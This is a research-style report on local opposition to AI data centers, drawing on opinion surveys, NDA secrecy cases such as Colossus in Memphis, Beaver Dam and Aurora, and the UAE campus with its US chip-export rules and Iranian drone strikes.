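Heering and Voeten found that Germans strongly preferred German or European data center operators to American or Chinese ones. The operator's origin had a large effect, even compared with substantial electricity price increases and different energy sources. People seemed to care a lot about who ran a data center when judging a specific project, even though a general reminder about sovereignty had barely changed their views.

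This is good evidence that naming the operator can change support, at least in Germany. But the operators compared had different nationalities, so the result doesn't show how Germans would react if a German company ran the building and rented all of its chips to an American AI developer. Americans judging an American company may also care less about sovereignty and more about the company's reputation.

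### What payments and better terms might change

Many opponents say they would accept a data center on better terms. In a Yale survey, 74 percent of respondents said they would be more supportive if developers helped offset their home electricity costs, according to Boise State Public Radio's *A new study shows public opposition to data centers could change* (2026). That figure could include people who would still be opposed, but less strongly.

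The prospect of higher bills reduces support for data centers. In POLITICO's poll, support for a local data center halved if it would add $10 to the monthly energy bill. If it would add $25, 48 percent of the people who had been open to a local project would oppose it.

The source of electricity also made a large difference in Global Strategy Group's poll. Voters opposed a data center in their community by 9 points, but supported one powered by clean energy instead of fossil fuels by 31 points. They opposed one with new gas or diesel generators next to it by 18 points. The poll's client wanted to promote clean energy, and respondents did not have to weigh it against a higher price or a later opening date. Still, the result for generators suggests that developers who put turbines on site to get power sooner may face more opposition.

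The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a survey experiment that tested which kinds of local investment people would want from developers. Researchers randomly assigned respondents to four conditions and compared their answers from before and after. This design can separate the effect of an offer from differences between the people who read it. But the experiment concerns what the company would fund, so it doesn't show whether people would react differently to an offer made only after officials had approved the project.

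Their earlier survey asked people to imagine a technology company negotiating a one-time tax rebate for all residents, and what amount would win their support for a local data center. The median among the 2,642 people who did not already support one was $10,000. The median rose with income, reaching $50,000 for households earning more than $150,000. Another 22 percent of non-supporters would accept only payments above $1 million.

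The institute estimates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is less than 2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of Colossus 1, so an AI company might find it affordable. But up to half of the non-supporters, who made up about 82 percent of the sample, would want more than $10,000, so roughly four in ten residents could still withhold their support.

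The prices people stated may also differ from what they would accept in practice. Nobody in the survey would receive or lose any money, so respondents could name a careless figure, or a high one in the hope of a better deal. The question did not identify a company or a site. A person could also accept the rebate, say that they support the project, and still join a lawsuit when the turbines start. Even if most residents accepted, the county would still have to approve the data center, and a few opponents can be enough to sue.

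The median can depend heavily on how an analyst treats extreme answers. The unsigned notes *Data Center Public Sentiment* analyze 2,523 responses to a survey with a similar question. One person asked for minus one dollar, and another for a 1 followed by 308 zeros. The median was $5,000 when supporters were counted as asking for nothing. It fell to $2,500 without requests above $1 billion, and to $1,000 without those above $1 million. Many people who gave huge numbers probably meant that no payment would be enough, so leaving them out understates how much money it would take to win support.

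### Reddit posts and comments at public meetings

*The Infrastructure Divide* reports that "resistance and secrecy" makes up 34.2 percent of the Reddit posts it found against data centers, which may be weaker evidence that secrecy matters than it first appears. Its researchers searched for terms such as "data center" and "server farms", removed irrelevant and little-read posts, and kept about 800 posts with 102,328 comments. Two engineers labeled 300 posts as for, against or neutral, and the language model DeepSeek v3.1 labeled the rest. The model's labels matched the engineers' almost as closely as the engineers' labels matched each other.

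The model classed 243 posts as against data centers and 96 as in favor, and gave a short explanation for each. Software then sorted the 243 explanations into groups by similarity:

| Group | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce resources | 104 | 42.8% |
| Community resistance and secrecy | 83 | 34.2% |
| Political opposition, such as calls for a national pause | 31 | 12.8% |
| Political and corporate accountability | 20 | 8.2% |
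| Unassigned | 5 | 2.1% |

The 34.2 percent figure overstates how many posts are about secrecy. The group's most typical words include "power", "grid", "planning", "tax" and "land", but no word for secrecy. Its example post complains that the government of New Brunswick, in Canada, was trying to attract a data center while warning of power shortages, which is more about inconsistency than secrecy. The researchers also counted news of a rejected data center as a post against data centers, so a link to an article about a successful protest could have been placed in the "resistance and secrecy" group without any mention of an NDA.

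The software sorted the model's explanations rather than the posts themselves, so the groups may partly reflect how the model summarizes. As the researchers acknowledge, Reddit users are also not representative of Americans, let alone of people who live near data centers.

A data center can attract a lot of attention even when the public doesn't know who is using it. One of the three news stories behind the most popular phrases concerned a data center in Wyoming. The headline said it would use five times as much power as the state's residents, "but no one knows who is using it". Four posts with the story's key phrase received over 41,000 votes and comments. The power figure may have attracted readers as much as the mystery did, and the researchers did not test the two separately.

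Comments at public meetings are even more one-sided than those on Reddit. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90 percent of comments on data centers across hundreds of local government meetings were negative. Speakers choose to attend, so this does not mean that 90 percent of residents are opposed. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) helps explain why meetings are more negative than the public. In May, 40.1 percent of adults would have considered signing a petition against a local data center, while fewer than one in ten would have acted in support of one. If everyone willing to act attended, about 80 percent of them would be opponents. Officials who judge public opinion by these meetings will overestimate opposition, but they may get a fairly accurate picture of who will campaign against them.

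Some researchers have used AI models to simulate residents' opinions. In *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), simulated residents supported data centers by a net 41 points in Taylor County, Texas, and opposed them by a net 5 points in Loudoun County, Virginia. These numbers are a model's guesses, so they can suggest questions for a poll but can't replace one. *Data Center Public Sentiment* compares simulated answers with a real survey and finds that the simulated ones "very much missed the mark" on local opposition, probably because opinion was changing fast.

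### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to vary whether officials kept a data center secret, when residents found out, or whether the AI developer owned or rented the site. The German experiment varies the operator, and the Virginia experiments vary the type of facility or investment. Zhang and Siddiki, in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them*, studied how people in northern Virginia want governments to regulate data centers, and transparency is among the article's subjects. But a preference for transparency rules doesn't show how people react when they discover that a project was kept secret.

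Research on housing suggests that such an experiment could find an effect. Cremieux's *Can the Truth Convince People to Like Data Centers?* describes a study by Monkkonen and Manville of 1,300 adults in Los Angeles County. Telling people that a developer would make large profits from an apartment building increased opposition by 20 points. The building was the same, so people were reacting to who would gain from it.

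A data center experiment could use three groups, who all read about the same invented site with the same water use, power supply and effect on bills:

- The first group learns before the county votes that a landlord will own the building and an AI company will rent it.
- The second group at first learns only about the landlord. After giving an opinion, its members read that the county has approved the site and that an AI company will rent it, because the landlord has just found its tenant.
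- The third group reads the same as the second, except that officials knew the tenant's name all along and had signed an NDA.

By the end, all three groups know the same facts about the site and its tenant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of the first group oppose the project, while opposition in the third group is 50 percent before they learn who the tenant is and 68 percent afterwards. Hiding the name would have lowered opposition by 10 points while it stayed secret and raised it by 8 points once it was revealed. If 61 percent of the second group ended up opposed, the delay would account for 1 of those 8 points and the concealment for the other 7.

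A fourth group could read that the AI company will own the building. Comparing this group with the first would test whether renting changes opposition when nobody hides anything. All four groups could also divide 100 points of blame among the landlord, the AI company and the county board, to check whether the Zurich results apply to data centers. Researchers would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference, so four groups would require about twice as many people as the University of Virginia's June survey.

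Such an experiment would measure anger, but not whether people had enough time to organize. Researchers could study that with real projects. They can't assign NDAs at random, but they could write to randomly chosen households near a site as soon as the developer files a public application, then compare how many people from the households that did and didn't get a letter attend the hearing, comment or sign a petition. Neighbors would talk to each other, so it would be better to choose whole neighborhoods or towns at random.

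## What individual disputes show

Without such experiments, individual disputes are the best evidence of what happens when residents find out about a data center. Reporters, lawyers and public records can often establish who knew about a project at each stage and what the parties had already committed. But reporters investigate a project mostly because people are fighting over it, so there is much less evidence about data centers that open without opposition.

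### Colossus 1 before Anthropic

In June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in the city. According to Anthropocene Alliance's *How Memphians are holding xAI accountable* (2026), xAI had negotiated privately with local officials, and residents learned of the project from the news. xAI saved time by using an abandoned factory and had the data center running in 122 days. Elon Musk says in Democracy Now!'s *Colossus Failure* that xAI needed a building and couldn't build one.

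Opponents organized despite the secrecy. Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) told Hendrix (2026), in *Inside SELC's Clean Air Case Against xAI in Memphis*, that local environmental groups had heard a big announcement was coming. They put out a statement the same day, asking how much water and energy the site would use and where xAI would get them. But xAI and the Chamber had already made their deal, so the questions came too late to affect the choice of site.

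Garcia says xAI originally planned a 150 MW data center running on grid power. The grid connection would have taken too long, so xAI brought in gas turbines, 18 at first. In August 2024 the SELC asked the county health department to require a permit. The department replied that this was a matter for the federal Environmental Protection Agency. The agency at first seemed willing to give an opinion but went silent after the presidential election.

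The SELC then arranged a flight over the site and counted 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis said xAI had told him that only 15 were operating. A second flight, with a thermal camera, showed 33 running. Like the officials in the wind farm study, the mayor relied on the developer for basic information, which in this case was wrong.

In June 2025 the SELC notified xAI that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. Officials had said that an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. Fortune (2025) reports that an SELC lawyer said that turbines had no such exemption and that the 364 days were over anyway. xAI got a permit in July and removed the temporary turbines. Garcia says it replaced them with permanent ones that have pollution controls, while IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI removed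 20 turbines and got permits for the remaining 15. Opponents had forced an improvement, but the data center had been running for most of a year by then.

Supporters of the project can point to the $25 million in taxes that SpaceXAI paid in its first year of operation, which made it the second-largest taxpayer in Shelby County, according to newmoney's *Έλον Μασκ*. The company maintains that its turbines have filters and that the air is still cleaner than the standards require. Bluewin's *Tollé : les quartiers noirs s'insurgent contre les centres de données* reports that the mayor plans to distribute $3.35 million to affected neighborhoods.

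Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood nearby, complain about a smell of burning and rotten eggs. The group Protect Our Aquifer says that Colossus 1 pumps 4.5 million liters a day from the source of the city's drinking water. SpaceXAI had promised to build a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling but suspended the project.

### What changed when Anthropic arrived

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1. The site had already faced lawsuits and a congressional probe (Wittenberg, 2026, *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center*). Because the dispute began before Anthropic's involvement, it offers a rare chance to see whether people blame a data center's tenant.

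Most of the people who criticized Anthropic's data center deal with xAI within a day write about technology or the climate. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andy Masley, who often defends data centers against claims he considers misleading. Masley wrote that he "would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center". A week later, the climate commentator Joshi called Anthropic a bad actor in *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all* (2026).

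The site's longtime critics mostly kept the same targets. House Democrats met with AI companies that summer and in July sent SpaceXAI their questions about the data centers' impact, according to Memphis Flyer's *U.S. House Democrats Demand Answers From SpaceXAI on Data Center Impact* (2026). In August KeShaun Pearson, who leads Memphis Community Against Pollution, told The New Region that Colossus 1 was a "textbook case" of elected officials promising economic mobility without listening to the people affected. The article mentions Anthropic's lease, but Pearson's complaint was about the officials.

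In November the national campaign group Climate Power made Anthropic its main target. Its statement, *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026), bases its title on the group's own pollution tracker. The statement mentions the rent Anthropic pays in Memphis, but is mainly about the $3.4 billion of gas generators the company has reportedly agreed to buy. Buying them would give Anthropic a more direct role in the pollution than renting chips does.

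Renting Colossus 1 therefore seems to have made Anthropic a target too, without reducing the pressure on SpaceXAI. This only partly fits the experiments on blame, in which participants directed most of their punishment at the intermediary. SpaceXAI did remain the main local target, but that may be because it was there first and owns the turbines. Anthropic got working chips without having to fight for permits itself, but the deal hurt its reputation somewhat.

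There is little sign that the new tenant changed conditions at the site. On the day of the announcement, 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center* predicted that the only useful thing Anthropic could do for the local environment would be to get the water plant back on track. The plant was still suspended when RSE Magazine's *États-Unis, pollution, consommation d’eau et bruit* reported on the dispute after July.

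Opposition has also spread to future projects. newmoney reports that nearby Olive Branch and Jackson tightened their zoning rules. In October, Scott (2026) defended a moratorium in Memphis itself in *The Memphis data center moratorium is about putting people first, not corporations*.

### The lawsuit over Colossus 2

The main court case is about a different site, a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line, that supplies electricity to Colossus 2. Mississippi regulators had decided that portable turbines could run there for up to a year without air permits. On April 14, 2026, the NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech for building and running the plant without permits. It sued under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups bring such cases.

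In June, the Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that shutting down the turbines would threaten national security because the Pentagon uses Grok. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's attempt to end the case, and on October 30 she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss it. xAI had argued that its turbines needed no permit because they were mobile, but Brown ruled that they are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

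The October 30 ruling removes one of xAI's main defenses, but Brown has not decided whether the company broke the law. When she issued it, she had also not ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which could restrict the turbines while the case continues.

The plant grew despite the lawsuit. The NAACP counted at least 27 turbines in April, with a capacity of at least 495 MW. By July state regulators counted 69, and the capacity was about 1,775 MW, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. This growth probably explains why estimates of the plant's potential emissions differ so much. Brown's summary of the complaint gives about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while the NAACP now estimates more than 5,000.

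Southaven residents also complain about the noise. Gaffney compares it to a plane that takes off but never leaves, and writes that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. SpaceXAI has promised to replace the temporary turbines with a permanent plant by July 2027.

Anthropic rented capacity at Colossus 2 only after the NAACP had sued, so it did not start this dispute. An injunction could still cut off some of the computing it pays for. Anthropic's contracts allow it to leave in spring 2027, possibly before the permanent plant opens.

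### Beaver Dam

Meta's $1 billion data center in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000 people, is the clearest case of a secret that lasted long enough. Wisconsin Watch reconstructed the sequence from public records:

- **December 1, 2023:** The city's development corporation signed an NDA with a shell company, Balloonist LLC. The corporation could not even disclose that the project existed.
- **July 2024:** The city council voted 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. Neither the agenda nor the minutes mentioned a data center.
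- **November 2024:** The council created a tax district to help fund the development. The agreement mentioned a data center, but the agenda and minutes did not.
- **February 2025:** The corporation announced a "potential data center project" without naming the company.
- **April 2025:** A news report identified Meta as the likely company.
- **December 2025:** Meta confirmed its role on Facebook, where the first reply came from a resident who would have liked the chance to decline.

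Meta was building the data center by January 2026 and expected to open it in 2027. Trent Campbell, who leads the development corporation, says the city was as transparent as it could be. He points out that the governor and other officials had identified the site for a major development as early as 2019, and that for months after the NDA was signed, nobody knew whether the data center would go ahead.

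Menomonie signed an NDA with the same shell company, but its project stalled soon after the announcement, possibly because the city had committed to less beforehand. Beaver Dam had approved an agreement with the developer and set up a tax district before its project was announced, while the only preparatory step reported in Menomonie was the change to a zoning definition. This fits the idea that early commitments make a project harder to stop, though Beaver Dam may also have been more welcoming because it had wanted to develop the site for years.

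### Peculiar and Tract's sites in Arizona

Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, opposed a data center before the city had approved it. Diode Ventures, a site developer, proposed the $1.5 billion project, called Harper Road Technology Park, and Data Center Watch names no company that would have used it. A group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar objected to the project's appearance, noise and likely effect on property values. After protests in June 2024, the city's Board of Aldermen sent the proposal back to the planning commission in August. On October 3 the commission announced an ordinance that removed data centers from the uses allowed in the city.

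That ended the project and kept other developers from building data centers in Peculiar. Residents had no well-known AI company to campaign against, but their objections would have applied to almost any tenant, so leaving the tenant unnamed gave Diode little protection.

Tract, another site developer, was more successful after a defeat. In May 2024 it withdrew its $14 billion plan in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, after planners criticized it and residents objected to the building heights, noise and strain on local resources. In August it announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, with the mayor's support.

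Tract may have recovered more slowly than the three months between the two announcements suggest, because it could have been working on the airport site before it gave up the first one. It is also unclear whether residents near the airport objected less or had less influence, since a mayor's support does not show that residents agreed.

### Aurora

Vantage Data Centers left a site in Aurora, Colorado, where the zoning allowed a data center "by right", so it did not need to ask the council to rezone the land. It had planned to build the 500 MW Trident Data Center there, next to residential neighborhoods, and could have received up to $39 million in city tax rebates, according to Out Front Magazine (2026).

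CBS News' *Aurora City Council votes against moratorium on new data centers* reports that in August 2026 the council rejected a six-month moratorium and asked city staff to write new regulations within 35 days. One councilmember pointed out that a moratorium would not affect Vantage because its application was already in the queue.

But residents kept objecting, and one said that residents had posted 171 pages of comments on the city's website in three weeks. In October Vantage said it was looking at sites farther from homes and asked the city not to adopt new data center rules for at least 90 days. Some residents suspected that Vantage was stalling. Mayor Mike Coffman answered the request with "a resounding NO", according to Denver7's *Vantage asks Aurora to freeze new data center rules*. The council voted down an indefinite moratorium that month.

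Vantage gave up the site on November 23, just before a council meeting. CBS News' *Aurora passes partial data center moratorium* reports that city staff learned about it from the news. The council then unanimously adopted a moratorium for much of the city until the end of September 2027 or until new rules are ready. The moratorium excludes undeveloped land farther east, which the city considers suitable for data centers.

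In a statement quoted in Denver7's *Vantage drops plans for Trident data center site after community concerns*, Vantage said residents' concerns led it to look for other sites. It estimated that the project would have created more than 3,000 construction jobs and 30 to 50 permanent ones. One speaker at the meeting asked the council to consider the families who depend on such work.

Residents won even though Vantage had the zoning it needed. A company that hopes to build elsewhere in the same state has other reasons to avoid a long fight. The city could also still have made the project less profitable, and the council discussed banning future sales tax incentives for data centers on the same night. Vantage is still looking for another site, so the opposition may have moved the project rather than ended it.

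Days later, residents learned that Microsoft wanted to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet in the same part of the city. Microsoft first applied in October and revised its application on November 20, according to city documents described in CBS News' *Aurora's plan to have no new data centers in the Colorado city* (2026). The city began its review on November 23. Out Front Magazine instead reports that Microsoft applied hours before the moratorium, and neighbors found the timing suspicious. The October date shows that Microsoft did not file at the last minute, though it may still have hurried because of the moratorium debate.

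Microsoft already owned the land and had stopped using NDAs with local governments in March, but residents didn't learn of its data center plans until about a month after it applied. Its October filing was a subdivision plat, a map that divides land into lots, where few people would look for news of a data center. Ending NDAs may therefore do little for residents unless somebody also tells them what the company has filed.

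### Early disclosure

A fair test of early disclosure needs a case in which residents knew the project's size, purpose and user before officials had committed to anything. None of the well-documented cases quite meets that standard.

West Feliciana Parish, which is getting a $10 billion data center, is probably the closest example of early disclosure leading to approval. The parish put its agreements online, but that doesn't show that residents had a say before officials negotiated them.

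Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, signed no NDA with Microsoft, and in January 2026 the company announced another 15 data centers there. Given its history with Foxconn, the village might have agreed to them even if it had signed one. It also wasn't told everything. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee criticized the lack of transparency about the first data center's water and electricity demands.

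Janesville, also in Wisconsin, may become a better test. In July 2025 the city announced that developers had approached it about a data center, and it invited proposals. It did not sign an NDA until two months later. By January 2026 it was negotiating with the developer Viridian Acquisitions over an $8 billion project but had not reached a decision.

The closest failure is the New Hill Digital Campus in Apex, North Carolina, the Natelli project mentioned in the discussion of trackers. Natelli applied under its own name for the town to annex and rezone the land. A local coalition objected to the noise, air pollution, and energy and water use, and Natelli withdrew in March 2026. The company said that the town was still deciding whether its zoning should allow data centers at all, and that it might return if the town decided to allow them (Gracia, 2026, *Proposed data center in Wake County is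 withdrawing its application*). It is unclear how early residents heard of the plan, so the case is better evidence that a project can fail when its developer is named than that it can fail when residents are told early.

Brighton, Colorado, had discussed an eight-building data center campus with planners since January 2025, and residents found out through records requests. Hundreds came to a council meeting in autumn 2026, though a few speakers welcomed the jobs and tax revenue. The developers had just withdrawn, but the council waited more than an hour into the public comments before announcing it, according to Denver7's *Plans for data center campus in Brighton halted*. The council then gave initial approval to a one-year moratorium. Brighton had kept quiet for about as long as Beaver Dam, but had not yet rezoned the land.

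### Comparing the cases

| Case | What residents did not know at first | What was in place when they found out | Owner and user | When they found out | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | The whole plan, then the number of turbines | A deal and a factory building | xAI owns it; xAI and later Anthropic used it | At the announcement, June 2024 | Running, with permitted turbines |
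| Beaver Dam | The data center, then Meta's name | An agreement and a tax district | Meta, through shell companies | February and April 2025 | Under construction, January 2026 |
| Peculiar | The user | No approvals reported | Diode; no named user | By June 2024 | Stopped by a zoning ban |
| Tract's first Arizona site | The user | Rezoning still needed | Tract; no named user | Before a rezoning vote | Withdrawn; similar plan nearby |
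| Trident, Aurora | The user | Zoning and a pending application | Vantage; no named user | Before construction | Site abandoned; search continues |
| Microsoft, Aurora | The application | Land and a pending application | Microsoft | About a month after it applied | Under review |
| New Hill, Apex | The user | Annexation and rezoning still needed | Natelli; no named user | Unclear | Withdrawn, may return |
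| Brighton | The talks with the city | Rezoning still needed | Site developers; no named user | More than a year into the talks | Withdrawn |

The projects that went ahead were the furthest along when residents found out about them. Those that still needed rezoning failed or moved. Trident is the exception, since Vantage left even though it had its zoning. How long a project stays secret seems to matter less than whether it stays secret until officials have made the decisions it needs.

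People opposed five of these projects without knowing whose AI models, if any, would run there. The prospective users avoided being named in the disputes but still lost the sites.

Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not a representative sample. The table leaves out projects that were approved quietly, so it probably makes secrecy look less effective than it is. It probably does the same for early disclosure, because projects that residents accept without argument also get little news coverage.

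The cases also differ in many ways at once. Trident was next to homes, while Meta is building in a commerce park. xAI, unlike Diode, could use an existing factory. Beaver Dam held its decisive votes in 2024, whereas Aurora and Brighton held theirs in the autumn of 2026, after Americans had turned against local data centers. If Meta had started two years later, the same secrecy might not have worked.

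### When voters reopen a decision

A newly elected local government may reopen a project that its predecessor approved. In King George County, Virginia, officials approved a $6 billion Amazon project and a tax abatement in December 2023. Early in 2024, a newly elected board voted to renegotiate the agreement, and in April it voted to reconsider the rezoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land. The county's early commitments gave Amazon something to defend in negotiations, but the two sides were still in dispute in March 2025, according to Data Center Watch.

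In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project a month later. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every town council member who had supported Amazon's data center. These results don't show whether voters were angrier about the data centers or about how officials had handled them.

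Port Washington, Wisconsin, may offer better evidence on that question. Residents have tried to recall Mayor Ted Neitzke, whom they accuse of secrecy about the $15 billion data center for OpenAI, though the city says it signed no NDA. The project was already under construction in January 2026, so removing him would punish him for how he handled it but would probably come too late to stop it.

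## Hosting abroad and on government land

Most of the projects described so far depended on a local vote about zoning, taxes or a moratorium. An AI developer can sometimes avoid such a vote by using a data center in another country or on land the US government owns. It then needs someone else's consent, and a national government may ask for much more than a county board would.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

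The largest AI campus outside the United States is a planned 5 GW site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The US and UAE presidents attended its launch in May 2025. The first phase is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, which the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The cluster will cost about $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In return for access to American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's US sites.

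Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the government that would hear complaints about the campus is very close to its developer. The UAE bans political parties, and its partly elected national council has only an advisory role. A lack of campaigning against the campus would therefore be weak evidence of public support.

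The project's backers say construction has gone quickly. Khazna, the company putting up the buildings, says it enclosed two 100 MW buildings within about a year of the announcement. It also says it avoided delivery delays during the war with Iran because it had bought hundreds of pieces of equipment early and stored them on site, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that the first chips had arrived. But in late October, with the first 200 MW due by the end of the year, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

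OpenAI's tenancy is less certain than the construction of the campus. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the campus, had still not signed a lease by September 2026. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress", and Khazna expects to hand over capacity to customers in 2026. These accounts are compatible, because construction can be on schedule before the best-known prospective tenant has committed. OpenAI also signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20–30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

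### Power, speed and alliance

The first argument for building in the UAE is electricity. In an opinion article for The National, the adviser Andrea Zanon argues that the country's real advantage is coordination, because state-backed companies plan the power plants, power lines and much of the demand together. An American site developer, by contrast, has to negotiate with a utility and wait behind other projects.

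The UAE still has to build the generating capacity for the campus. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centers used about 3. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost 9 terawatt-hours a year, and the whole campus would use about 44, a quarter of current national consumption. State companies have financed a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centers. Together these would roughly match two of the five gigawatts planned for the campus. People living near the gas plant have no equivalent of the Clean Air Act lawsuit that the NAACP could bring in Mississippi.

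According to the alliance argument, American chips will spread somewhere, and the United States gains if they spread through partners that depend on it. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that his country was "all in on American tech" and that the campus could serve about half the world's population, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Those people's access would then depend on the UAE and US governments, which they did not elect.

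### Washington as the permitting authority

For a data center in the UAE, the approval most likely to stop the project comes from the US Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may receive advanced AI chips. A BIS rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three groups receive them without a license:

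- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries, and with no expiry date.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license or must ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides these requests within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS issued the rule without inviting public comment, as US law allows for export controls. Americans who think the chips should stay in the US therefore had fewer formal opportunities to object than Aurora residents had with one data center.

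The rule's explanatory text requires G42 and Core42 to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the April date. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control experts said they had never seen such a condition and did not know how the companies could meet it. Becoming a US company could mean incorporating in a US state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting sensitive parts of the business under a separate US-controlled board. The regulation itself is stricter, because it ends the authorization on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise and does not mention becoming a US company.

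June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its current status without restructuring G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). If she is wrong, the UAE will have to choose between controlling its leading AI company and supplying it with chips. If the status expired, new shipments would depend on licenses, but the expiry would not by itself remove chips already in the country, so deliveries before April strengthen the UAE's position.

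Other Gulf states get different terms. Saudi Arabia's company Humain received permission in 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, the same as G42, but it still depends on a license that the US government can revoke. In November 2026 the United States approved 300,000 chips for Qatar. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that up to 200,000 of them will go to American-owned data centers in Qatar. Ownership matters here because US courts can reach an American owner, which is a different reason than in an American county. A foreign landlord, however, can spare an AI developer some blame at home.

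Critics have long worried that chips in the Gulf could end up in China, and the United States once barred large exports to the region for that reason. BIS now keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to make chips harder to divert, but these measures do not control who uses the chips remotely.

Critics also worry about the leverage each side has over the other. The United States can withhold chips, while Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Another Abu Dhabi company bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether this purchase influenced the chip approvals. Nobody has established that it did, but the lawmakers promised to investigate if their party won Congress in November. The Democrats' midterm gains could create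 trouble for the project, although the people who live near it cannot vote in American elections.

### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

The objection that data centers in the Gulf could be attacked was theoretical until the war that began in February 2026. Iran responded to US and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from fighting the fires, according to Fortune (2026).

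AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers and meant to keep working if another zone fails. The Bahrain region lost one zone in March and went offline entirely when it lost a second in April. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the damage exceeded what the system was designed to withstand and that the outages affected some banks.

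In September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain because the site supplied intelligence to the US military. Published damage reports do not confirm that reason. The case still shows how third-party hosting can spread risk to customers, since a bank that rents space in an American cloud can lose service when the host is attacked, whatever the bank itself does.

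None of these reports establishes that Iran has damaged a site for training frontier models. AWS runs ordinary cloud services in the region, and Khazna says all of its existing data centers kept operating. A company that loses a data center while training a model can restart from a saved copy if it has chips elsewhere, but a government that must keep its data within its borders may have nowhere to move it.

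Stargate UAE is a more prominent target. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. The location had not been public, so Iran's military had learned more about the site than residents and journalists had. A campus of that size is hard to hide anyway, and the satellite images that researchers use to estimate its power could also help an attacker target it.

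In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising the 5 GW plan. Four of the six people who described the deliberations said the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, drone interceptors and jamming equipment, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The first phase would stay where it was, with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

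Each site in a dispersed campus needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, and training is less efficient when the chips are far apart. Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5–20 million, and security consultants put advanced protection at up to 5 percent of construction costs. Spreading the campus out would also give it more neighbors. The US rule approves companies without listing their addresses, so G42 could presumably put chips at several sites without a new American approval for each.

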